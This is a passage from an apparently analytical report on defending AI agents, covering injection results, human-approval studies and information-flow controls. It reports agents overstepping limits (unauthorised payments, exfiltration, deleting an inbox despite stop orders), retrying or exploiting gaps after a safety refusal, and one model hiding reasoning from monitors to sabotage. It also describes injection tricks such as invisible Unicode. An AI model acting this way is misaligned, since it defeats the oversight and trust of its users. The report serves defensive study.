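After the exercise, Anthropic's staff discussed the prompt in the company's Slack workspace, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The prompt could now reach those agents as ordinary workplace data, without anyone having to deceive an employee, as the exercise had required. The team added a distinctive marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

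Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists "pasted text in user messages" among the behavioural differences between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A developer who has tested one model with pasted prompts should therefore repeat the tests before switching to the other.

### Mistakes and overreach

An agent that resists injections can still misunderstand its user or exceed its authority. Anthropic says that auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager" behaviours, actions that go beyond what the user wanted, before they take effect, which means it misses about one in six. This figure doesn't measure how often auto mode detects prompt injections.

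OpenAI tested how often its models caused unintended harm in realistic workplace software, such as email and sales systems. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but each could be completed safely. In some runs, the models received only the task. In others, they also received a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
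|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Astra did much better than Sol, which supports the claim that resistance improves with each model. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, so the rates for everyday work should be lower. But even with the policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of these tests. A spending cap would limit the loss from each transaction even if nobody detected the mistake.

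Models also differ in how they respond to a refusal. OpenAI tested agents just after Auto-review had blocked an action. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by repeating a similar command. In 0.3% it exploited gaps in a deliberately weak configuration. Astra never tried to get around the refusal. When the obstacle was a warning from the environment, such as an access error, Sol looked for another way to complete the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

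Monitoring may become harder as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra can control its chain of thought better than Sol can and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests where researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. Astra broke fewer restrictions than Sol overall, but a company can't assume that a new model will make every layer of defense stronger, because the same abilities that help it resist an attack may help it hide a harmful action.

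### When a developer could remove a hard limit

A test with no successful attacks can still leave considerable risk. If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the highest success rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

If no attack succeeds in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is about 3/*n* for large *n*. No attack succeeded in Opus 5's 129 browser scenarios, so treating them as independent trials gives an upper limit of about 2.3%. The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of what the agent will face, but attackers don't choose their methods at random.

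Suppose a company expects its payment agent to receive 1,000 hostile invoices a year and will accept an average of one successful theft every ten years. Then at most one attack in 10,000 can succeed on average. To support that figure with 95% confidence, testers would need to run about 30,000 independent attacks with no successes.

Those attempts would have to come from skilled attackers who know how the agent works and can adapt to its defences. They would need to target the company's actual tools, including the weakest, and include prompts that reach the agent through a deceived employee. The company would also need separate evidence about the agent's own mistakes. None of the published results above comes close to meeting this standard.

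A result this strong could justify removing a limit that blocks a lot of useful work, if the company can absorb the largest possible loss. It wouldn't justify giving the agent unrestricted access to the company's bank account, where one successful attack could do more harm than years of avoided inconvenience would make up for. A payment cap that never blocks a legitimate payment is worth keeping even if the model seems almost perfect at resisting attacks.

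The standard can be much lower when the damage is small or reversible. An agent that edits a copy of a document in a sandbox can work without approval for each change, because a classifier's misses do little harm there. Anthropic provides a confined environment for Claude Code so that it can run unattended. That hard limit makes it reasonable to trust the model with the remaining decisions.

Anthropic has continued to add both kinds of protection. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that, alongside the new model, the company introduced a classifier for coding agents' actions and an open-source sandbox that security teams can inspect.

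A company that removed a limit would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every reported prompt-injection evaluation, but Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.

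## Whether human review catches harmful actions

Rules don't cover every action, and a developer may not trust the model to judge the ones they miss. The developer can then ask a person to review those actions, as the Rule of Two requires for an agent that has all three of the properties it lists.

The user often has information that the software lacks. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. An injection makes the agent copy the individual invoices into `report.csv` and then ask to send it to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, so a simple rule that checks only those would let the file go, but a user who opened the file would see the individual invoices and know it was wrong.

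A person can also refuse an action for a reason nobody wrote down, such as the auditor having changed firms last week. The user or their employer usually has to answer for what the agent does, which is another reason to let them decide. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore treats oversight as one of the main ways to keep an agent to its user's intentions, rather than a fallback for when the model fails.

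### Forms of review

| Form | What the person does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval per action | Allows or refuses each tool call | Requests are frequent and show little context |
| Approval of a plan | Edits or accepts the steps before work starts | A harmless step can have harmful details |
| Review of a draft | Checks finished work before it takes effect | A long draft can hide one bad line |
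| Interruption | Watches the agent and stops it | The harm may come before the person reacts |
| Two-person approval | Needs a second person to agree | Both people may trust the same misleading screen |

Products often combine these forms of review. Claude Code still lets users approve each action in its Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser, lets users edit the plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions, according to Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a person, who can change its details before it runs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) contrasts this option with simply approving or rejecting the action.

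Draft review works best when the agent first finishes a sensible unit of work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends showing all the changes in that unit together so that a person can judge related actions as a whole.

Some companies require two people to approve large payments. The same rule for an agent's actions could help when an attacker has deceived the user, as in Anthropic's exercise with the pasted prompt. A colleague who hadn't read the attacker's email might have asked why a routine set-up needed cloud credentials. None of the studies described below tested two-person approval.

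### What a 93% approval rate does not show

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure had reached 97%, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests pay less attention to each one.

The approval rate alone can't establish that. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *s* the share of harmless requests that users approve, and *m* the share of harmful requests that they approve. Then

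approval rate = (1 − *h*)*s* + *hm*

The approval rate in Anthropic's data would be almost the same whether or not users could recognize harmful requests, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and users approve 93% of the harmless ones. The overall approval rate is 92.9% if they refuse every harmful request, and 93.0% if they approve harmful requests as often as harmless ones.

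Anthropic found that experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new users. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* puts the rates at roughly 20% of sessions for people with fewer than 50 sessions and over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to have stopped checking each step and started watching for signs of trouble. People who stay with a tool for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the start.

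Anthropic doubts that relying on users to interrupt an agent will keep working. The user has to notice that the agent is going wrong, which gets harder as its commands become more complex or as several agents run at once.

Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of individual requests in Anthropic's August data, according to the blog post *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026). The post concludes that people judge overall direction well. They may read plans more carefully than single commands, but they can also reject a safe plan just because they want the work done differently.

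### Studies that planted harmful actions

To measure *m*, researchers have to plant harmful requests and count how many people approve. Few controlled studies have done this with AI agents.

The largest study is Anthropic's own, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, Claude Code's classifier for actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

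Anthropic adds that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. The testers therefore blocked 137 of the commands that auto mode blocked and six that it let through. Asking a person about everything auto mode let through would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what, and they had no project to protect. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify, since it was making auto mode the default. The test also favoured the classifier because it used clearly dangerous commands, which anyone reading them could recognise. The best argument for human review is that users can catch actions that only they would recognise as wrong.

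Hossain and colleagues tested actions of that second kind. They asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions about email, documents and purchasing, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
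| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last display would state that the attachment came from the individual invoices and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organising those facts is less certain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, stating the effect made no difference, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display.

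Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who don't work in software as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. In another group, a model reviewed the actions first and referred the doubtful ones to a person. The model referred all seven, but the people then approved 46% of them.

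Some of those approvals may reflect what the participants wanted. For example, most were happy for the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. Preference less easily explains why about a third of both groups let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

The detection rates in these three studies differ too much to average, likely in part because harm appeared more often in some studies than in others. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were harmful, compared with a single prompt per session in Anthropic's. Real attacks are rare, so Anthropic's set-up is closer to ordinary use in this respect.

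### Studies of noticing and checking

Other experiments measured whether people noticed a problem, without asking them to approve an action. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had compromised. One agent, for instance, ranked job candidates after reading a CV with a hidden instruction. Only 8.6% of people who saw a single warning at the start noticed anything odd, compared with 20% of those who saw a reminder beside every answer and 25% of those interrupted by an alert. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the comparison between warnings is less reliable.

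*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 programmers an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

A visible failure made them more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a failed check, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are small, but a user who has just approved a long run of harmless commands may be similarly inattentive.

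A better display doesn't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

### When review can work

For a person to stop a harmful action, five things have to happen:

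1. The software asks about the action.
2. The person pays attention.
3. The screen shows what will really happen.
4. The person understands why it is harmful.
5. The refusal takes effect in time.

The chance that the person stops a harmful action is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. If each of the five steps has a 90% chance, the person stops about 59% of harmful actions (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Improving one step can't make up for another that is very weak, so a perfect display helps little if the person has stopped reading it.

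### Few requests

*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* reports that testers in Anthropic's study caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after more than 50 prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found through interviews and a survey that software practitioners' monitoring depends on time, fatigue and how risky the task feels.

The simplest remedy is to stop asking about actions that can't do much harm. Anthropic's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. If a user would otherwise have seen 100 requests, one of them harmful, and the sandbox removed 84 harmless ones, the harmful request would be one of the 16 left. This helps only if the harmful action still triggers a request, and damage inside the project folder, which the agent may freely change, would not trigger one.

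A classifier can also decide the routine cases. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-risk changes themselves, such as those to production systems. But in Yan's study, people often approved actions that a model had flagged for review. A fixed ban on the most serious actions is safer than a warning, which a tired user can dismiss.

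### A reviewer who can judge the action

Anthropic gives this command as an example of what an agent might ask to run:

`find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`

The command deletes every file whose name ends in `.tmp` in the current folder and all the folders inside it. A developer can usually work this out and consider whether any of those files matter. An office worker may not understand the command, and would then have no basis for approving or refusing it. Cowork has a fixed boundary, so office workers don't have to make this decision.

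Expertise helps reviewers, but it isn't enough. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers who called themselves advanced fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Li and colleagues found that technical professionals noticed slightly fewer attacks than other participants. They suggest that experts concentrated on the quality of the agent's work and trusted the process without checking it.

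A developer can make the question easier instead. Before the deletion runs, ordinary code could list the matching files. The office worker could then recognise their own documents by name and decide whether to delete them, without having to understand `-exec`.

### A display that the agent does not write

Many agents describe their own actions to the user. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a short summary can hide the decisive step, and that the system that acted may also write the explanation justifying the action. If an injection controls the agent, the attacker can influence that explanation, so even a reviewer who reads it carefully may approve an action it doesn't describe.

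The summary can be wrong even without an attack. In research by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant used an agent to order a pizza. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

The request should therefore come from the harness, which has the actual tool call. Even then, hidden characters can mislead the reviewer. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, includes invisible characters and others that change the order in which text appears. An agent could draft a two-line reply that also carries a password in invisible characters, or use an address in which a Cyrillic letter replaces the Latin letter it resembles. Careful reading won't reveal either trick, so software has to remove such characters or mark them for the reviewer.

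An exact display may also leave out the reason an action is harmful. In the invoice example, the name `report.csv` doesn't show what the file contains. To address this, Hossain and colleagues have trusted software record which files the agent used to make each new one. In their tests, the software detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. Missed violations could falsely reassure a reviewer who relied on the software, so Hossain and colleagues link each statement to the recorded events behind it.

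### One approval for one action

The action that runs must be the one the person approved. Suppose the user checks `report.csv` and approves an email with it attached, but the agent replaces the file's contents before sending the email. The tool, recipient and filename are unchanged. To prevent this, the harness can compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of the complete request and the attached file. It computes the hash again just before sending and asks for a new approval if the two differ.

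When a user sets a standing "allow" rule instead of approving a single call they have seen, the agent can make every future call that fits the rule's pattern without asking, including calls it writes after reading an attacker's text. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, 43% of active Claude Code users had rules as broad as `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files or opens network connections.

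NVIDIA rejects standing approvals for actions that break a sandbox's limits, and it would bar agents from some actions even with one-time approval. For example, the user has to make any changes to an agent's configuration file by hand.

Standing rules can also fail because people avoid deciding. Yan asked a third group to set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, a smaller share than the group that reviewed each action individually. The "allow" rules let through 15 overreaching actions, and participants approved another 133 when asked. The "never" rules blocked all 31 that they covered. Yan assigned some later participants only to this group, so the comparison between groups is not fully randomized.

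### Time to refuse

At the median review times in Hossain and colleagues' study, 100 requests would take about 64 minutes with the full log and 27 minutes with the short description. However, reviewers given the short description approved more than half of the harmful requests. A developer who expects people to read the full log has to allow about an hour per 100 requests or send fewer of them.

People who have to interrupt an agent have even less time to review its actions, because the agent keeps working while they think. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched agents operate a screen, with the plan in one panel and the actions in another. Eight described switching between the panels, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

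Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text in the prompt, so nothing forced the agent to wait. A harness can enforce the wait by holding each consequential action until a person answers and treating silence as a refusal.

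## How much useful work the restrictions cost

Information-flow control, which CaMeL and FIDES use, could reduce the number of approval requests, but it blocks some legitimate work, and specialists disagree about how much.

The security company Sophos writes in SC Media that pilot projects have failed because companies constrained their agents until they were no longer useful. It argues that the agents people want tend to need the whole lethal trifecta. Girrens and Wang, who built SPA, also think that strict integrity rules will always prevent some useful work, because so much ordinary work involves acting on information from outsiders.

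Microsoft's *Information-flow control* presents the same technique as a way to give agents more freedom. If labels show that an action is safe, the agent can take it without asking for permission. Kravchenko and colleagues accept that labels can leave an agent stuck, but think a system can give it ways to recover.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark whose lead author, Edoardo Debenedetti, later led the work on CaMeL. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace. The version that Costa and colleagues used has 97 ordinary user tasks, such as making a booking or a payment, and 36 injection tasks, which are things an attacker wants done.

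For an attack run, the software pairs a user task with an injection task from the same environment and plants the attacker's instructions in data that the agent will read. In the version most researchers use against these systems, the attacker knows the agent's tools and specifies which ones to call. Ordinary code then checks whether the agent achieved the user's goal and whether it achieved the attacker's; it can achieve both or neither. Each score is of little use without the other, because an agent that refuses every task would block every attack but complete no work.

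The scoring code recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with its policies switched on, but Costa and colleagues checked by hand and found that none was real. One kind of error was counting an attack as successful even though the policy had blocked the tool call.

### The results side by side

| System and benchmark | Model | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with it | Successful attacks, without and with |
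|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 84% | 50% | 152, then 0 |
| SPA, AgentDojo | gpt-5.4-nano | 53% | 29% | 4 of 949, then 0 of 949 |
| APPA, AgentThreatBench | Three models from 2026 | 90% | 71% | 235 of 720, then 0 of 720 |
| APPA, Bench-Corp | The same three | 91% | 89% | 197 of 600, then 0 of 600 |
| FlowSeal, SPR | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76% | 72% | 31.8% of private items leaked, then 0.5% |

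The FIDES percentages are plain averages of the four environments, and the APPA figures pool three models and two prompt styles. APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the combination of model and prompt style.

Some agents in the "without" column already have some protection. SPA's 53% comes from an agent that still writes its whole plan before reading anything and has only the label checks turned off, so the full design may lower the score by more than 24 points. FlowSeal is compared with an agent whose prompt tells it to check for consent. Shim and colleagues chose that defence's 75.9% as the best result among five prompt-based defences, and they give no figure for benign tasks with no defence. FlowSeal's attack figures cover one kind of attack, in which an outsider presents a request for private data as work on a shared document.

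Because of these differences, the table can't be used to rank the systems, but it shows losses of useful work ranging from two to 34 percentage points.

The FIDES paper also reports that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent that has to obey the same policies. The basic agent completes only about 42% of tasks. FIDES is therefore a better way to obey the policies than adding them to an ordinary agent, but it would still complete far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent.

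### The cost depends on the work

The four environments differ widely, which the average doesn't show. Data-dependent tasks (last column of the table below) are those that no fixed plan can complete.

| Environment | Unprotected agent | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Data-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
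| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

If *w*ₛ is the share of an organisation's tasks that resemble environment *s*, and *u*ₛ and *v*ₛ are the completion rates without and with the defence, the expected loss is

Σ *w*ₛ(*u*ₛ − *v*ₛ), taken over all environments *s*

An organisation whose tasks all resembled the workspace ones would lose 16 points, compared with 46 if they all resembled the banking ones. So both sides of the dispute could be describing their own customers accurately.

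Travel is the exception, because the restrictions don't reduce the basic agent's useful work there. Many travel tools are allowed to run even after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no confidential data leaks, and none does in these tasks. FIDES still hides the text in variables, which GPT-4o had trouble using.

Most of the overall loss came from the model's difficulty in working with hidden data. With the policies off, so that FIDES hid text but blocked nothing, the average fell from 84% to 61%. Turning the policies on blocked some actions and lowered it to 50%. Using OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, raised FIDES's result on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. A stronger model should further reduce the loss from hidden data, but it can't do much about the loss from blocked actions, since the policies forbid those actions whichever model proposes them.

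The gap also narrows when attacks are common, because injections divert an unprotected agent from its user's task. Under attack, the unprotected agent's average fell to 72%, while FIDES stayed at about 50%.

### Which tasks fail

Some tasks fail because the defence works as designed. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment. Once the agent has read the file, FIDES treats its context as untrusted and blocks the payment. The harness cannot detect that the user wanted the agent to follow those instructions. Costa and colleagues classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as data dependent and the other 77 as possible in principle under their policies.

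SPA is stricter. It rejected about 53% of runs before the agent called any tool, typically because the plan passed an untrusted tool's output to an action that required trusted input. If each task counts equally, the agent completed 51 of the 97 tasks with the label checks off and 27 with them on. Girrens and Wang suggest that labels on individual fields, different requirements for different arguments, and narrow exceptions after an explicit check could recover some of the lost tasks.

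Other tasks fail because nobody wrote the policy they need. Kravchenko and colleagues tested whether each system would send a record to the person entitled to it and withhold it from anyone else. Both FIDES configurations they set up blocked all 30 unauthorised deliveries, but also all 30 authorised ones, because their policies didn't connect a record to its rightful recipient. APPA also blocked all 30 unauthorised deliveries, but completed 24 of the 30 authorised ones. The comparison is weak evidence about FIDES in general, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the policies for FIDES, which competes with their own system, but it does show that a missing rule can look like a fault in the whole approach.

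FlowSeal has a similar weakness, which the 72.4% figure doesn't measure because none of the tasks behind it involve private data that should be shared. When the owner was willing to consent and sharing was the right outcome, FlowSeal's agent shared the data in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61–86% for agents with prompt-based defences. It also asked for consent less often. This would be a serious drawback for an assistant whose job is to pass on medical or financial records to the right people.

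The planner may also fail because it can't see what it needs. Costa and colleagues found that GPT-4o mixed up variable names, and in one Slack task it fetched a list of channels it didn't need, which made its context untrusted. SPA has an optional mode that hides the descriptions of the installed tools, to protect the planner from malicious ones. The planner then makes up the tools it needs, and software looks for real tools that match. About three quarters of runs failed at the matching stage, and the agent completed 14.1% of tasks before any label checks.

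Girrens and Wang also split the AgentDojo tasks into conversations of several requests and let the planner see the values saved from earlier requests. Overall completion rose only from 62.5% to 65.9%. Banking improved from 56.2% to 81.3%, but travel, with 20 tasks, fell from 70% to 50%. Seeing earlier values may not help in every domain, though 20 tasks are too few to be sure.

A few losses are artefacts of scoring. In three memory tasks on AgentThreatBench, APPA's agent usually gave a correct answer in a restricted format, and the scorer marked it wrong because it lacked an exact phrase.

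### Giving a blocked agent a way forward

APPA's two-point loss on Bench-Corp is the best evidence that strict rules can preserve most useful work. When APPA blocks a call, it lists permitted steps that would let the agent proceed, including using a disposable branch. Kravchenko and colleagues removed these aids one at a time. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of tasks with both, 56.5% without branches and 35% without the suggested steps. No attack succeeded in any of the three versions, so the aids raised task completion without any observed loss of security.

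But Kravchenko and colleagues designed Bench-Corp themselves to exercise APPA's features. Its 20 office scenarios include sending a legal packet, processing a wire transfer and reporting on a promotion round without revealing candidates' ages. On AgentThreatBench, which other people built, APPA's loss was 19 points. I expect a company's first deployment to lose more than in either test, because its staff would write the policies without knowing the tasks in advance.

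The added expense and delay seem modest by comparison. FlowSeal raised the average cost of a run from $0.092 to $0.109 and increased latency by 37%. Shim and colleagues measured this during an attack, when the agent kept rewriting messages that FlowSeal had blocked, so the increases may be smaller when fewer messages are blocked.

### Zero attacks and proofs

No attack succeeded in APPA's 1,320 protected runs, but Kravchenko and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove attacks impossible. If the runs were independent, the 3/*n* rule would put the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate at about 0.2%. But the runs repeat at most 44 task designs with different models, prompts and random seeds. If runs of the same design tend to succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is closer to 44, and the limit rises to about 7%. Neither limit applies to an attacker who studies APPA and writes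 a new attack.

An attack success rate of zero can also come from the model rather than the defence. Kravchenko and colleagues dropped AgentDojo after GPT-5.6 Luna, with no defence, resisted every injection in 160 workspace runs and in 60 more runs covering five families of attack. GPT-4o had obeyed 31%. Even a defence that did nothing would score zero in such a test. SPA's zero is also weak evidence, though less so, because only four of 949 attacks succeeded with its label checks off. APPA's own tests are more informative because attacks succeeded in about a third of the runs without it.

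A proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as its assumptions hold. The assumptions differ:

- FIDES's proof of explicit secrecy treats the model as deterministic, relies on correct labels and leaves out timing.
- APPA's theorems say that a call which fails a release check can't run unless a registered authority approves that exact call. They assume accurate descriptions of the tools and correct code for checking and cleaning data. The authority may itself be a model, and it can approve the wrong thing.
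- FlowSeal's theorem says that protected records can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the model that checks the content makes a mistake. The leaks that Shim and colleagues measured, up to 3.3% of private items, fall within this exception.

SPA's formal rules for accepting a plan depend on the deployer's policies in the same way. SPA and FIDES both treat the user's request as trusted, so the pasted prompt in Anthropic's exercise would have passed their integrity checks. Only a secrecy label on the credentials could have stopped the theft.

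### Adoption in products

According to the Sophos article, no mainstream agent harness has adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern, including Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. Microsoft's releases show that this claim is too broad if applied to data-flow designs in general, but it is still roughly right about what most people use.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. FIDES, which Microsoft calls experimental, includes a quarantined model. Once a developer turns FIDES on, it hides untrusted text from the main model by default. Microsoft also worked with GitHub to add label checks to Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, where users have to turn them on with a hidden setting. So far, the checks cover only selected tools from GitHub's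 own server. Google's Chrome agent only partly follows the dual-model pattern.

So at least one widely available agent includes information-flow control, as an experimental feature that few of its users are likely to have turned on. None of these releases includes figures on how much work the checks block.

Some of Microsoft's choices limit how much useful work the restrictions prevent. In Agent Framework, a tool that the developer forgot to label counts as trusted and public. This lets existing agents keep working, but the restrictions don't block an injection that arrives through such a tool. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. On GitHub, files from public repositories count as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted, so an agent that uses only one kind of repository can work without interruption.

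In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. The agent reads confidential sales figures from Priya and then a question from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them. Only Alex may read a text based on both messages, so the agent can't reply to Marco without him. This prevents a leak, but if a single label covered everything the agent had read, it also couldn't send a reply that only thanked Marco for his message.

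### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Benchmarks can't show how often such interruptions happen in practice, because whoever builds a benchmark chooses its mix of tasks. A company that already runs agents could find out by adding the labels and logging the calls the policy would block, but letting them run. Reviewers who know the work could then judge which calls in a random sample were legitimate. The optimists would be right about that company if the policy would have stopped 2% of legitimate tasks, but at 30% most staff would probably turn the checks off.

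The log can't show whether a blocked agent would have found another way to complete the task, and APPA's results suggest that this matters a great deal. To find out, the company would have to randomly assign some users or tasks to an agent with enforcement and the rest to its current agent. It should count completed tasks, approval requests, elapsed time and model costs. It should also count the hours staff spend writing and repairing policies, which none of the benchmark scores include.

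A trial of flow control should include a comparison agent with the protection the company would otherwise use. Anthropic's sandbox removed most approval requests in Claude Code without tracking any labels, so flow control has to justify any loss of useful work compared with a sandbox as well as with an unrestricted agent. Skilled attackers would need to test both the agent with flow control and the comparison agent, with time to adapt to each. Microsoft and GitHub are well placed to run this trial because Copilot CLI already has a switch for flow control.

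## How to decide which controls an agent needs

Most companies have to choose an agent's controls without results from a trial like that. They can start with five questions about the agent.

| Question | Lower-risk answer and the control it calls for | Higher-risk answer and the control it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write what the agent reads? | Only trusted staff: least privilege | Outsiders: a quarantined model or source labels |
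| What secrets can it reach? | None: ordinary access rules | Private records or keys: remove them, use a credential broker, and restrict where output goes |
| What can it change or send? | Drafts and copies: a sandbox | Live records, money or messages: narrow tools, a policy engine and a separate account for each job |
| Can someone notice and undo an error in time? | Yes: logs, backups and a cap on the total damage | No: a delay, a ban or approval beforehand |
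| Is a competent reviewer available? | Yes: approval for rare, serious actions | No: a fixed limit, or no deployment |

Suppose a company that rents out flats wants an agent to handle repairs. The agent would read and answer tenants' emails, look up their files and book contractors. The files contain phone numbers, staff notes and front-door codes.

### Who can write what the agent reads?

Anyone can send the company an email. Staff also paste parts of old emails into tenants' files, so outsiders can write some of the text in those files too. The developer has to trace every source this way, including the tools. Anthropic points out that a company can inspect a tool on its own machines and keep it at the same version, but a tool on someone else's server can change after the company has approved it. Anthropic advises trying unfamiliar remote tools on fake data first.

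David C recommends that when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule taken from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While the repairs agent handles a tenant's email, it could open that tenant's file and request a repair to their flat, but couldn't open a neighbour's file. The software must identify the tenant by a login or something equally strong, because an attacker can forge the sender's address.

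An agent that reads only text written by employees still needs limits. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both.

### What secrets can it reach?

An agent's secrets include any it could fetch with its credentials. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counts access keys and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's blast radius.

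The contractor needs the door code but the repairs agent doesn't, so the booking system can add the code to the contractor's job sheet after the agent makes the booking. A credential broker adds a token to a request in much the same way.

An agent needs stronger isolation if it can run code, because a script can read any file that its account can open. The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to a locally run model with no outside connection. Its scale for isolating computing runs from no isolation to dedicated hardware. For especially risky work, it recommends a disconnected environment with the tools and information downloaded beforehand. The repairs agent runs no code but must reach the email and booking systems, so a sandbox that allows only those connections would suit it.

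### What can it change or send?

An agent needs separate permissions when its jobs require different access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The company reviews this access only once, when it deploys the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. These actions appear in the logs as those of a trusted agent, so nobody notices them quickly.

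In another of their examples, a support agent keeps relying on permissions it obtained at start-up. The software should instead check each call when the agent makes it. The repairs agent could use one account to read a tenant's file and another to make bookings, so neither account can do both.

### Can someone undo an error in time?

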